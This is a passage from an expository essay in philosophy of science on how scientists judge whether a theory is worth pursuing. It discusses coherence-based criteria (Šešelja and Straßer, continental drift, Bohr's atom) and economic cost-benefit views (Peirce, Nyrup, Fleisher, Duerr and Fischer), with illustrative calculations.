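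The philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt went further in her doctoral thesis, *The Promise And Pursuit Of Scientific Theories* (1985), arguing from historical cases that scientists typically defend their decisions to pursue a theory by appealing to its promise. In *Indices of Theory Promise* (1992), she set out several signs of promise. Some are historical, such as a record of refining the theory's concepts or solving problems more accurately. Others can be present from the start, so they could guide a theory's first supporters. Fischer discusses two of these, analogies and experimental strategies.

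Ernest Rutherford, for example, compared the atom with the solar system, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. On Whitt's account, an analogy like this is most useful when scientists understand the familiar system in detail, their theory of it is well established, and the correspondence is exact. There must also be possible similarities that nobody has checked, because the analogy is no longer a sign of promise once scientists have checked them all.

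John Dalton's work on atomic weights shows what Whitt means by an experimental strategy. Chemists could weigh the hydrogen and oxygen in water, but they could not count the atoms. Dalton assumed that compounds are as simple as possible, so that water contains one atom of each. The oxygen in water weighs about eight times as much as the hydrogen, so on this assumption an oxygen atom weighs about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. The right figure is sixteen, because water contains two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. Dalton was wrong about water, but his assumption gave chemists atomic weights to measure and eventually correct.

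Whitt also valued connections with other fields. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (1988) describes three ways a theory can gain better concepts for solving problems: refining its own, borrowing from theories in other fields, and achieving greater consilience, which means accounting for a wider variety of independent facts. Borrowing and consilience both add connections of the kind that coherence requires. Whitt started from ideas about problem-solving, whereas Šešelja and Straßer started from BonJour's theory of coherence and wanted a single framework for both accepting and pursuing theories.

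### The four criteria

Šešelja and Straßer compare a new theory to a painter's first sketch. It would be silly to criticise the sketch for lacking colour, but it might convey depth in a way that none of the finished paintings do. They likewise look for strengths in a new theory, especially ones its rivals lack, and ask whether its supporters have a plan for dealing with its weaknesses.

Šešelja and Straßer's criterion of potential explanatory power counts the significant explanations that a new theory already offers. BonJour instead counted unexplained anomalies against a system, and a new theory usually has many. An explanation is significant if it covers something that rival theories cannot explain, or can explain only weakly, for instance by creating a new conceptual problem. It is also significant if it deals in a new way with one of the field's benchmark problems. Classical physics could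 not account for the spectrum of light that hot bodies give off, so any theory that could do so offered a significant explanation. Copernicus mostly explained planetary motions that Ptolemy's followers could already predict, but in a new way.

Šešelja and Straßer deliberately let the scientists of the time decide what counts as a benchmark problem or a proper explanation. This makes the criterion usable in any period, but in a scientific revolution the two sides may disagree about these standards. They concede that their account may not work for the most radical changes in standards.

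A theory's potential inferential density depends on how much it explains from a unified core of hypotheses (the internal part) and on whether it has significant links to other theories (the external part). A link is significant if the other theory is established, or if the dominant theory has failed to connect with it. Christiaan Huygens made such a link when he explained light by analogy with waves in water and sound waves in air, which were already familiar.

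Another of their examples is the way Galileo's physics, Kepler's astronomy and the Copernican system were linked. All three were still in dispute, so their agreement was a weak reason to believe any of them but a better reason to work on them, because progress on one was likely to help with the others.

Potential consistency also has two parts. Internal consistency counts in a young theory's favour, but Šešelja and Straßer tolerate contradictions in a theory that explains a lot. Their main example is Bohr's model of the atom. According to classical electrodynamics, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and fall in almost at once. Bohr stipulated that it doesn't do so in certain orbits, but used classical mechanics to calculate those orbits. His predictions were so much better than anyone else's that physicists kept working on the model despite the contradiction.

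The value of external consistency depends on which other theory is involved. Agreement is significant if the other theory is established in a different field, or if it is still under development and the rival contradicts it. Whether a young theory agrees with the dominant theory in its own field doesn't matter, since any conflict will disappear if the young theory replaces the dominant one. Penalising such conflict would also favour theories that extend the existing framework, whereas Šešelja and Straßer think science needs both extensions and alternatives.

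Even if a young theory won acceptance in its own field, any conflict with another field would remain, so agreement with that field is valuable. The lamp hypothesis about the dormice, for instance, relies on facts about melatonin that physiologists will still accept whichever explanation of the late hibernation is right. However, Šešelja and Straßer don't treat a conflict with another field as fatal. Adam Smith's economics, which included forces such as self-interest, seemed incompatible with the Newtonian idea of a balance of forces in nature until people distinguished forces in economics from forces in physics.

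This rule depends on where one field ends and another begins. In the sixteenth century, astronomy and physics were separate university subjects, so Copernicus's conflict with Aristotle's physics could count as a conflict between fields. Šešelja and Straßer treat it as a conflict between rivals, because Aristotle's physics and Ptolemy's astronomy belonged to a single framework. The rule also doesn't account for how well supported the rival is. A theory is less likely to succeed if it contradicts a rival that has passed tests for centuries than if it contradicts one that already faces problems, and a scientist has reason to consider this when choosing a project.

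The last criterion, programmatic character, is not in BonJour. A theory has it if its theoretical and methodological framework lets scientists carry on despite the theory's problems and work towards solving them. Šešelja and Straßer compare this to what a funding body expects from applicants, who need not have solved every problem but should be able to explain how they will tackle the main ones.

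Bohr's theory did well here too. His first calculation implied that ionised helium should emit light at exactly four times the frequencies of hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected in 1913 that his measurements gave a ratio of about 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, although it must move slightly as the electron circles it. Hydrogen's lighter nucleus moves more, and allowing for this changed the predicted ratio to 4.00163. Physicists could keep improving the model in this way without resolving its central contradiction.

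Immanuel Velikovsky's theory of planetary upheavals also contradicted established physics, but it had nothing to make up for this. The events it was meant to explain came from myths and scripture, and historians had no good reason to think that most of them had happened. Velikovsky had no systematic method that others could use to develop the theory or correct its mistakes. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the theory was not worth pursuing, and that its conflict with physics was only part of the reason.

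### Continental drift from Wegener to Holmes

Šešelja and Erik Weber apply these ideas to continental drift. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He had two main rivals. Permanentists held that the continents and oceans had always been roughly where they are now. Contractionists held that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, so that its crust wrinkled into mountains in some places and collapsed to form oceans in others.

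Šešelja and Weber use a stricter version of the criteria, which requires a theory to do well in every important respect. They regard meeting this requirement as sufficient but not necessary for a theory to be worth pursuing, since a theory might make up for a serious weakness with an exceptional strength.

Wegener's theory explained why continents on opposite sides of an ocean had similar fossils, as palaeontologists already knew they did. It also explained why earthworms and snails that could hardly have crossed the water lived on both sides. Permanentists had no good explanation for these facts. Contractionists proposed land bridges that had since sunk, but this conflicted with isostasy, the well-supported principle that the Earth's crust floats on denser material. A bridge made of light continental rock could not sink into a denser ocean floor. Drift also explained why rock layers in India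 and southern Africa matched, and why glaciers had covered parts of southern Africa and Australia when other regions were warm.

The single hypothesis of drift accounted for all of this, whereas both rivals needed extra assumptions or left some of the facts unexplained. Drift also fit better with isostasy than contractionism did. Physicists had also found that radioactive materials in the crust produce heat, which made it doubtful that the Earth was cooling as much as contractionism required.

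Drift did worse than contractionism on external consistency. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that earthquake waves travel through the Earth as if its interior were solid and rigid, which seemed to leave no soft layer for continents to move through. Contractionism did not have this problem. Šešelja and Weber's stricter test has no separate consistency requirement. They ask instead whether supporters of drift had a way to work on its conflicts, so the case depends heavily on programmatic character.

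Wegener had a reply to the objection that continents could not plough through the ocean floor. He used other scientists' gravity measurements to estimate that the crust under the oceans was no more than 5 kilometres thick, while the continental blocks were about 100 kilometres thick. On these figures, ocean crust blocked at most a twentieth of a continent's leading edge, and the rest moved through the softer material underneath. Geologists now know that the rigid layer beneath old ocean floor is also up to about 100 kilometres thick. But the historian Naomi Oreskes, on whose work Šešelja and Weber rely, argues that Wegener's model fitted what scientists knew in the 1920s. It also gave them a question they could investigate, namely how the material under the crust behaves.

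A plan of this kind is enough at the start, but Šešelja and Straßer hold that scientists should demand more as time passes. Scientists should expect the theory's supporters to solve some of the problems they had plans for, or at least to find plans for problems they had not yet addressed. If a plan fails and nobody has another, the theory becomes less worthy of pursuit, and the problems the plan was meant to solve also count against it.

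Supporters of drift made progress of both kinds in the 1920s and 1930s. The table shows how they dealt with four objections.

| Objection | Wegener's reply | Later replies |
|---|---|---|
| Continents cannot plough through the ocean floor | The crust under the oceans is thin, and the material beneath it can flow | Currents carry the continents along, so they don't need to plough through anything |
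| No known force could move them | The Earth's rotation and the tides might | Heat from radioactivity drives the currents |
| Earthquake waves show that the interior is rigid | Rock can resist a brief shock but flow under slow, steady pressure | A rigid material need not be crystalline, or the layer might melt from time to time |
| There seemed to be glacial deposits near Boston, which drift placed in the tropics | The deposits may not be glacial | High mountains could have had glaciers even in the tropics |

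The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed the currents in the late 1920s. He thought radioactive heating would make the material under the crust circulate slowly. Where currents rose beneath a continent and spread apart, they would pull it in two, and the stretched region between the halves would become new ocean floor. This connected drift with radioactivity, which was a difficulty for contractionists. Even Jeffreys, who still found drift very unlikely, admitted that Holmes had made it physically possible. In 1934 the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz, who had invented a way to measure gravity accurately at sea, concluded that such currents must exist.

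The evidence for drift also improved. In 1923 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit travelled to South America to compare its east coast with the coast of his own country. He found that some rock formations resembled their counterparts across the Atlantic more than they resembled much nearer formations on their own continent. He concluded that the two coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart.

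Work on drift almost stopped in the 1940s, partly because of the war. This should count against the theory by the standard of growth, but Šešelja and Straßer allow for how many people are working on it and what resources they have. Otherwise scientists could make any theory unworthy of pursuit just by ignoring it. The allowance is reasonable, but it makes it harder to tell when a theory has run out of promise.

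Šešelja and Weber conclude that geologists in the 1920s and 1930s could reasonably refuse to accept drift, but could not reasonably dismiss it as not worth investigating. Many supporters asked only that it be investigated. The American geologist Chester Longwell, for example, suggested testing drift as a working hypothesis alongside others. Bailey Willis, by contrast, was still calling it a fairy tale in 1944.

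This seems right, but the standard for programmatic character is fairly easy to meet. The forces Wegener suggested were about a million times too weak, yet Šešelja and Weber count these forces in the theory's favour because they gave scientists something to check. Šešelja and Weber do not assess the rival theories, and they accept that contractionism and permanentism may have been worth pursuing too. The case therefore shows that drift deserved some geologists' time, but not how much compared with its rivals.

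### How several theories can be worth pursuing at once

This result is a problem only if just one theory can be worth pursuing. According to Šešelja and colleagues, someone who claims that a theory is worth pursuing for a scientific community may simply be judging that work on it would serve the field's goals. Someone who makes the claim about an individual is usually telling her what she should do, given her training, equipment and interests. An American geologist in 1925 could therefore agree that drift deserved investigation and still spend his career mapping the Appalachians.

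Scientists can judge a theory worth pursuing if it passes a certain threshold, and any number of theories may pass. They can also compare theories, but there may not be a single best one. One theory might explain more while another has better links with neighbouring fields, and there may be no agreed way to weigh these advantages. The best set of projects also need not include the best individual project. Suppose a research council considers theories A and C equally promising and B slightly less so. If C would take the entire budget, but the council could afford A and B together, it may do better to fund A and B.

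Thomas Kuhn thought that science needs rational people to disagree about which theory to choose, because with a shared procedure everyone would make the same decision at the same time. In 1996 Alexander Rueger argued similarly that if all scientists followed the same rules for pursuit, they would all work on one theory, and science would lose the diversity it needs. Šešelja and colleagues reply that several theories can satisfy the same rules, so scientists who agree on which theories are worth pursuing can still choose different ones.

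The reply shows that diversity is possible without disagreement, but not that it is guaranteed. Everyone might agree that three theories deserve attention and then choose the same one, because that is where the jobs are. General relativity's slump suggests that this kind of neglect can last for decades. Differences in training and taste will often lead scientists to choose different theories, but keeping several theories in development may require paying people to work on the unfashionable ones.

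### Future coherence, robustness and Fischer's objections

Šešelja and Straßer give two reasons for using their criteria. A theory that meets them is more likely to become coherent enough to accept, and pursuing such theories makes science more robust, meaning better able to keep explaining the world when an accepted theory fails. To illustrate the second reason, they borrow the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never take it into dry dock. If the ship is sinking and the sailors cannot repair it, they need another one, and somebody must already have started building it.

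Robustness explains why so many of the criteria refer to the dominant theory's failures. Scientists are most likely to abandon the dominant theory because of facts it cannot explain or established theories it contradicts, so a theory that handles these would be a good replacement. This argument assumes only that accepted theories sometimes fail, as they often have, and that scientists will then want a coherent replacement, not that coherence is evidence of truth. The argument from future coherence does need some connection between coherence and truth. Without one, a theory's chance of becoming coherent is no reason to expect that pursuing it will lead to accurate knowledge.

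Fischer raises two objections. The first concerns programmatic character, which the account needs to explain why scientists should pursue a theory that is currently incoherent. BonJour's theory contains nothing like it, so Fischer asks whether programmatic character is a properly epistemic criterion at all, and notes that Šešelja and Straßer give no answer.

His own discussion suggests an answer. He draws on the philosopher Will Fleisher, who in 2022 described "inquisitive reasons", which are reasons to expect that pursuing a theory will help inquiry succeed, whether or not they are evidence that the theory is true. Bohr's plan for improving his model made work on it more likely to produce knowledge without making the model itself more probable. Programmatic character is epistemic in this broad sense. This answer weakens the view, however, because coherence is then only part of what makes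 a theory worth pursuing, and in the cases of Bohr and Wegener it mattered less than the plan for dealing with incoherence.

Fischer also suspects that the criteria conflict. The more closely a theory's core hypotheses are connected, the harder it is to change one without affecting the others, so a theory with high inferential density may be hard to develop. The case of continental drift partly supports this. The fossil evidence did not depend on Wegener's mechanism, so Holmes could replace the mechanism completely. But the close mathematical connections in Bohr's theory helped him correct it, because he could identify which assumption to change from a discrepancy of 0.04 per cent in the helium spectrum. A tightly connected theory can be easier to correct when the fault is in a simplifying assumption, but harder when it is in the core.

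*Rationally warranted promise* argues that the account is too narrow because it doesn't cover toy models, which scientists deliberately make unrealistic. The Ising model, for example, represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that point either up or down and affect only their neighbours. No further work would make it acceptable as a literal description of a magnet, but physicists have learned a great deal from it about how materials become magnetic as they cool. Šešelja and Straßer could reply that they set out to assess theories that might one day be acceptable, and that toy models need a different standard. But a physicist with time for only one project may have to choose between a toy model and a young theory, and potential coherence gives her no way to compare them.

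## The view that coherence is one benefit to weigh against research costs

A physicist choosing between a toy model and a young theory can ask what she is likely to learn from each and how much work each will take. Some philosophers think scientists should always decide what to pursue this way. On their view, coherence with background knowledge counts in a theory's favour because it helps scientists learn more from their research on the theory or do that research with less work. Other benefits can outweigh coherence if they are large enough.

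### From Peirce to Nyrup

The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who spent some thirty years as a scientist at the US Coast Survey, where he measured gravity with pendulums. The average of four measurements is typically twice as accurate as a single one, but it takes sixteen to double the accuracy again, so at some point the money is better spent elsewhere. Peirce published a mathematical note on this problem in 1879 and called the subject the economy of research. Fischer reports that Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer recently argued that Peirce was concerned with which data to pursue, not which theories. That may be true of his early work, but he later wrote about hypotheses in the same terms.

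Peirce used the word "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make the fact unsurprising. He thought such reasoning only justified putting the hypothesis on "the docket of cases to be tried", whereas many philosophers now treat it as a reason to believe the hypothesis. Hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", he wrote, and testing each one takes time, energy and money, so scientists have to decide which to test first. He told them to consider the cost of a test, the value of the hypothesis and the effect on their other projects.

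In 2008, Daniel McKaughan argued that abduction, for Peirce, was largely about which hypotheses deserve further work. Earlier readers had mostly taken it either as an account of how scientists think of hypotheses or as a reason to accept them. On McKaughan's reading, Peirce held that a hypothesis should get high priority if testing it would be easy, interesting and informative.

In *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* (2014), Nyrup used this idea to avoid an old problem. A hypothesis that would explain a great deal isn't obviously more likely to be true, and inferring that it is may be wishful thinking. Nyrup replies that explanatory power is primarily a reason to test a hypothesis, because the more a hypothesis would explain, the more valuable it would be to find out that it is true. He quotes the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who pointed out that anyone can pile up boring truths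 about nearby objects and that "what we want is significant truth".

One of Nyrup's examples, which he takes from the historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin, shows that a hypothesis can be worth testing even when people think it is unlikely to be true. In the 1950s physicists could not explain certain particle decays. The masses suggested that the decays came from one kind of particle, but the principle of parity conservation, on which nature treats left and right alike, implied that they came from two. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that the weak force violates the principle, and they suggested experiments to test this. Others had mentioned the possibility, but nobody had offered it as a solution to the puzzle, and it had attracted little interest. Many physicists still expected the experiments to find no violation. Richard Feynman bet fifty dollars to one that they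 wouldn't, which makes sense only if he put the chance of a violation below about 2 per cent. He lost, but even at his odds the experiments were worth doing, because a violation would overturn a basic principle of physics.

### Calculating expected worth

Nyrup's model multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, and for simplicity it leaves out costs. Fischer subtracts the costs from the expected gain in knowledge. A simple formula in the same spirit is

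$$\text{expected worth} = pV + (1-p)L - C$$

where *p* is the chance that research on a theory succeeds, *V* is the value of success, *L* is the value of what scientists learn if it fails, and *C* is the cost. The numbers below are invented. The first theory fits background knowledge well. The second contradicts much of it, so it is less likely to succeed and scientists would have to develop new methods to work on it, but its success would change far more.

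| Theory | *p* | *V* | *L* | *C* | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Disruptive | 0.02 | 600 | 5 | 12 | 4.9 |
| Disruptive, with a higher value | 0.02 | 1,000 | 5 | 12 | 12.9 |

The coherent theory is the better project if the disruptive theory's success is worth 600, but not if it is worth 1,000, and the ranking changes at 680. The ranking is about equally sensitive to the disruptive theory's chance of success. If success is worth 600, raising that chance from 2 to 2.3 per cent puts the disruptive theory ahead, and no scientist can estimate such a chance that precisely.

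The lessons of failure matter too, especially for a theory that will probably fail. Even with the disruptive theory's value at 600, the two theories would be equally worthwhile if *L* were 25 for both, and the disruptive theory would be more worthwhile if *L* were higher. Physicists sometimes have good reason to expect a high *L*. *Rationally warranted promise* describes "No-Lose Theorems", arguments that a project will teach scientists a lot whatever happens. Before 2012, for example, physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider either to find the Higgs boson or to rule it out. Ruling it out would have been just as informative, because their best theory of particles relied on it.

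Fischer doubts that anyone can do such calculations in practice. They require a single unit for knowledge and expense, a complete list of possible outcomes, and a probability for each, and basic research seldom provides any of these. He thinks the approach still settles easy cases, such as a choice between two projects with equal expected gains but different costs. It can also help in harder cases by showing what people disagree about. For example, two physicists who accept every other number in the table may find that they disagree only about whether the disruptive theory's success would be worth more than 680.

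### Three ways coherence can make research worthwhile

Coherence can raise a theory's chance of success, raise the value of success or lower the cost of the research. The next table shows the effect of each change separately, starting from a theory with few links to the rest of science. What researchers learn from a failure is worth 5 in every case.

| What coherence changes | *p* | *V* | *C* | Expected worth |
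|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 80 | 11 | −2.25 |
| Chance of success | 0.10 | 80 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Value of success | 0.05 | 100 | 11 | −1.25 |
| Cost | 0.05 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.10 | 100 | 8 | 6.5 |

First, coherence with background knowledge can make a hypothesis more likely to survive testing. Physiology might, for example, lead zoologists to expect that street lamps delay hibernation. But the background knowledge must itself be well supported, because two speculative ideas can fit together well without making either more probable. Fischer gives an example from particle physics. According to the naturalness principle, a good theory shouldn't need extremely fine adjustment of its parameters, but the mass of the Higgs boson seems to need such adjustment. Supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle, would remove the need. Many physicists counted this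 agreement with naturalness in supersymmetry's favour, but critics thought a shaky principle and an unconfirmed theory were being used to support each other. Experiments have so far found none of the predicted partners.

A theory with many links to other fields can also be worth more if it succeeds. If the lamp hypothesis succeeded, zoologists would learn something about hamsters, hedgehogs and other mammals that live near people, whereas the soil hypothesis would explain one late winter in one colony. But coherence can also lower the value of success, because scientists learn less from a result they already expected. The disruptive theory has such a high value in the first table because it would force other fields to change. Whether coherence raises or lowers *V* depends on whether the theory adds to what scientists in related fields already know or merely repeats it.

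The most distinctive part of the economic view is its claim that coherence lowers the cost of research. Scientists working on a well-connected theory can borrow results and techniques instead of developing their own. *Rationally warranted promise* cites the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology, which brought together genetics, zoology, population biology and palaeontology and gave researchers in each field access to the others' findings. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, makes a similar point about analogies, which can let scientists apply a way of modelling they already understand to a new subject. This saves them the work of learning to use a model from scratch, even if the analogy is not evidence that the new model is correct.

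A zoologist testing the lamp hypothesis can buy a standard melatonin test and copy the design of experiments on hamsters. For the soil hypothesis, she would first have to work out what to measure. How much she saves depends on her expertise as well as on the theory, since a soil chemist with no experience of hormones would save less. Melatonin tests are also cheap because earlier scientists paid to develop them, and a neglected theory may look expensive to test only because nobody has made that investment. Peirce advised considering a project's effect on other projects, and the first project on a disruptive theory may be poor value by itself but make later ones affordable.

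### Does coherence have to indicate truth?

Only the first of these routes requires coherence to make success more probable. If coherence raises the value of success to 100 and lowers the cost to 8 but leaves the chance of success at 0.05, the theory in the second table goes from −2.25 to 1.75. Coherence can therefore make a theory worth pursuing without providing any more reason to believe it.

But the theory is now worth 1.75 instead of 6.5, well below the disruptive theory's 4.9. Someone who thinks that coherence has nothing to do with truth should also be less pessimistic about the disruptive theory's chance of success, which would widen the gap. So whether coherence is evidence still matters to someone choosing between projects, even if it doesn't decide whether coherence counts at all.

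Scientists had good reasons to work on the theory of cosmic inflation long before they had much evidence for it. In the early 1980s physicists proposed that the universe had expanded exponentially during a tiny fraction of its first second. The standard big bang model agreed with observation, but only if the universe began in a very special state. For example, radiation from opposite sides of the sky has the same temperature to about one part in 100,000, although on the standard model those regions had never been in contact. Inflation would mean that they had been in contact before the expansion separated them. It would also explain why space is so nearly flat, and how tiny quantum fluctuations grew into galaxies.

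The value of success was therefore high. Research on inflation required moderate resources, because cosmologists could work out many of its consequences with general relativity and standard quantum field theory. The chance of success was much harder to judge, since inflation also needed an exotic form of matter that nobody had observed. Inflation became part of mainstream cosmology within a few years. However, according to *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation*, the first observations in its favour took about twenty years, and cosmologists still disagree about how strong the evidence is.

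### Improbable theories and the ulcer case

A critic could object that scientists who pursue improbable theories will mistakenly accept some false ones and build further false theories on them. Nyrup's full model allows for this danger by including the harm of accepting a false hypothesis, which the simpler formula leaves out.

A field that pursues only improbable theories and accepts them after a single test can end up believing mostly false ones, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80 per cent of true theories and 5 per cent of false ones pass a test, and that scientists accept whatever passes. They test 1,000 theories that each have a 2 per cent chance of being true. On average, 16 true theories and 49 false ones pass, so about three quarters of the accepted theories are false. If each theory had a 10 per cent chance of being true, only about 36 per cent of those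 accepted would be false.

Most of the fault, however, lies with the standard of acceptance. If scientists also require each theory to pass a second, independent test of the same quality, the proportion of false theories among the accepted ones falls from 75 to 16 per cent. They can pursue an improbable theory for years without using it as a premise for anything else. The extra testing adds to the cost of pursuing disruptive theories, which is a further advantage for coherent ones.

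Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, replies more generally that an inquisitive reason, one that favours work likely to help inquiry, can even be evidence against the theory. Testability is a strong reason to work on a theory, because scientists will learn something whichever way the test turns out, but it hardly makes the theory more probable, since most testable theories are false. Even an anomaly can prompt useful work, as it did for the Copernicans. Edward Morley kept looking for the ether after the failure to detect it in 1887. He never found it, but he greatly improved his experiments, and physicists could use the improvements for other purposes.

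Fleisher's main example is the bacterial theory of ulcers. In 1980 most doctors believed that excess stomach acid, often brought on by stress, caused peptic ulcers. Treatments based on this theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study seemed to show that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless began to investigate whether bacteria were responsible. They had seen bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, and they knew that the 1954 study had not used the silver stain that made such bacteria easy to see. This was enough to reopen the question, though not to show that bacteria caused ulcers. Marshall later drank a broth containing the bacteria and became ill, and he and Warren went on to win a Nobel Prize.

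Fleisher supposes that in 1980 a reasonable person would have given the bacterial theory a probability of 0.15. It was still a serious possibility, but practically nobody was working on it, and almost all the research effort was going to a theory with a probability of 0.85. Kitcher argued in 1990 that some ways of dividing scientists among theories serve a field better than others, and this division looks like a poor one. The neglect was therefore a reason for Marshall and Warren to work on the bacterial theory, although it was also some evidence that the theory was false, since other experts presumably had grounds for ignoring it.

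It doesn't follow that 15 per cent of researchers should have joined them. The first few people to work on a neglected theory usually each achieve more than the hundredth, so a small group may be enough until its results improve the odds. The economic formula can represent this if *p* is how much one more team would raise the chance of success, but then *p* depends on what everyone else is doing as well as on the theory.

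The bacterial theory conflicted with an accepted finding about the stomach, but it fitted the rest of medicine well. Doctors knew that bacteria caused many other diseases, and they already had stains, culture methods and antibiotics. Reusing existing methods saves work, but the methods may rest on assumptions that don't hold for the new problem. Marshall's first attempts to grow the bacteria failed because the laboratory followed its usual practice of throwing the plates away after two days. The bacteria grew only when some plates stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday in 1982.

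Fleisher holds that inquisitive reasons can justify work on a neglected theory only if it is a live option, meaning that there is some evidence for it or a good reply to the evidence against it. Flat-earth theories don't meet this requirement. Without it, inquisitive reasons might seem to justify work on any theory, since scientists learn something from every failure. The expected-worth formula gives a similar result. When the chance of success is close to zero, a project's worth is roughly the value of what scientists would learn from its failure minus the cost of the research, so the project is worthwhile only if those lessons outweigh the cost.

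Coherence can also make a hypothesis more informative when it fails. If the lamp hypothesis fails, zoologists learn that either light doesn't suppress melatonin in dormice as it does in other mammals, melatonin doesn't control when dormice hibernate, or the village lamps are too dim to matter, and they can test each of these possibilities. If the soil hypothesis fails, they learn only that the soil isn't responsible.

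Fleisher also has to explain why some things that help research are not good reasons to pursue a theory. He imagines a scientist who works slightly better after a good sandwich, and whose favourite sandwich shop is near the laboratory that studies theory A. The shop would help her inquiry, but it seems irrelevant to whether theory A is worth pursuing. Fleisher says that the standards of inquiry exclude such considerations because they are usually weak and trying to include them all would overwhelm people. Fischer replies that a strong enough effect would then count, for instance if one laboratory had no food at all. He suggests separating the merits of a theory from those of the place where someone would work on it. By that distinction, savings from coherence mostly belong to the theory, because its links to physiology are the same wherever the zoologist works.

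### Accounting for many constraints at once

The economic approach also supports a way of choosing hypotheses that Duerr and Wolf call constraint-omnivorous inference. A constraint is any accepted fact, observational or theoretical, that scientists use as a guide when constructing new theories. Scientists have a reason to pursue a hypothesis if it would account for many constraints at once.

Duerr and Wolf developed this from an idea of the historian Michel Janssen, who had argued that Copernicus, Darwin, Einstein and others all traced striking coincidences to a common origin. Janssen considered such reasoning strong evidence for a theory and thought it usually identified a cause. Duerr and Wolf's version is more modest, because it justifies pursuing a theory but not accepting it. It is also more general, because the explanation need not be causal and the hypothesis may account for a constraint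 just by fitting it into a wider body of theory.

Duerr and Wolf use dark matter as an example. In the 1930s astronomers noticed that galaxies in clusters move too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them together. By the early 1970s astronomers had also found that gas and stars far from the centre of a galaxy often orbit as fast as those closer in, when they should be slower. Unseen matter was one of many possible explanations for the first problem, and few people had considered what the second might mean. In 1974 two groups of astronomers argued that large amounts of unseen matter around galaxies would account for both, and the idea began to attract much more attention. Duerr and Wolf interpret the case for dark energy, which supposedly makes the universe expand faster and faster, in a similar way.

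Satisfying several independent constraints can make a hypothesis much more likely to be true. Suppose that one of 1,000 equally plausible hypotheses is true, and that three independent constraints each rule out 90 per cent of the false ones. Each false hypothesis then has a one in 1,000 chance of satisfying all three, so on average about one of the 999 will pass. A hypothesis that satisfies all three therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of being true, up from 0.1 per cent. This is a strong case of the first route, in which coherence raises the chance of success.

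The result depends on three assumptions. The constraints must be correct, since a mistaken one could eliminate the true hypothesis. They must be independent, because three consequences of a single background theory count as one constraint. And the hypotheses must be able to fail them. If scientists can adjust every hypothesis until it fits, all 1,000 will satisfy the constraints and the probability will stay at 0.1 per cent. Duerr and Wolf are rather generous here, since they allow a hypothesis to account for data by adjusting its parameters. Their example, the standard model of cosmology, fits an enormous amount of data with only six or seven adjustable parameters. The fit is impressive because the data far outnumber the parameters, and a hypothesis that fitted eight data points with seven parameters would deserve much less credit.

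Duerr and Wolf give two justifications for this kind of inference. The first, from Šešelja and Straßer, is that a hypothesis that accounts for many constraints could become highly coherent. The second, an economic one, is that such a hypothesis offers large explanatory benefits at a reasonable cost. Duerr and Wolf prefer the economic justification because it also gives credit for simplicity and for suggesting further research, which are hard to count as evidence. The economic justification can also cover toy models.

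### Who sets the weights

In *Rationally warranted promise*, Patrick Duerr and Enno Fischer give the fullest version of the economic view, which they call the virtue-economic account. They measure the benefits of pursuing an idea by the theory virtues it has or could reasonably develop, such as explanatory power, unification and accuracy. The costs are the mental effort of working on the idea and the benefits scientists give up by not pursuing alternatives. Simplicity, coherence and a clear plan for further research all reduce the effort. Coherence therefore counts as a benefit and also lowers the costs, so an evaluator has to be careful not to count the same advantage twice.

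On this view, the benefits and costs are weighed by an ideal scientist who knows all the relevant science of her time, cares only about the goals of science and chooses the best means to them. Real people's judgements deserve weight to the extent that they come close to this ideal, which requires expertise and impartiality. Duerr and Fischer think that funding agencies and hiring committees already look for these qualities in expert referees, and often find them. But the people who know most about an established theory have usually built their careers on it, so they may be least impartial about ideas that threaten their field.

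Even ideal judges have to decide how much each virtue matters, and critics have called such decisions arbitrary. Larry Laudan complained that if all scientists have their own reasons for preferring theories, there is no real agreement about what makes a theory preferable. Martin Carrier objected that philosophers assemble their lists of virtues ad hoc and could easily add or remove items.

Duerr and Fischer reply that an evaluator must test her weights. She starts with a "virtue matrix", a list of virtues and their relative importance, and compares it with her general views about science and with exemplars, past theories she regards as outstanding. If these conflict, she revises one or another until they agree. Someone who valued consistency above everything, for instance, would have to reject Bohr's model of the atom. If she is confident that physicists were right to work on it, she should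 give consistency less weight. Duerr and Fischer expect different evaluators to end up with similar weights because most will choose similar exemplars.

They don't use numerical scores, but made-up ones can show how far such testing can go. Suppose an evaluator considers only coherence with background knowledge and explanatory promise, and scores each out of ten. Coherence has weight *w*, and explanatory promise has weight 1 − *w*.

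| Choice | Coherence | Explanatory promise | Weight on coherence that favours the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus over Ptolemy | 3 against 7 | 8 against 5 | Below 0.43 |
| Conventional history over Velikovsky | 9 against 1 | 5 against 7 | Above 0.20 |
| New theory A over new theory B | 8 against 4 | 4 against 6 | Above 0.33 |
| New theory C over new theory D | 9 against 3 | 5 against 6 | Above 0.14 |

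If an evaluator thinks that Copernicus's theory deserved work and Velikovsky's did not, she must give coherence a weight between 0.20 and 0.43. Any weight in that range favours C over D, so this choice isn't arbitrary. But the range doesn't settle the choice between A and B. An evaluator with a weight of 0.25 will choose B and one with a weight of 0.40 will choose A, even though they agree about Copernicus and Velikovsky.

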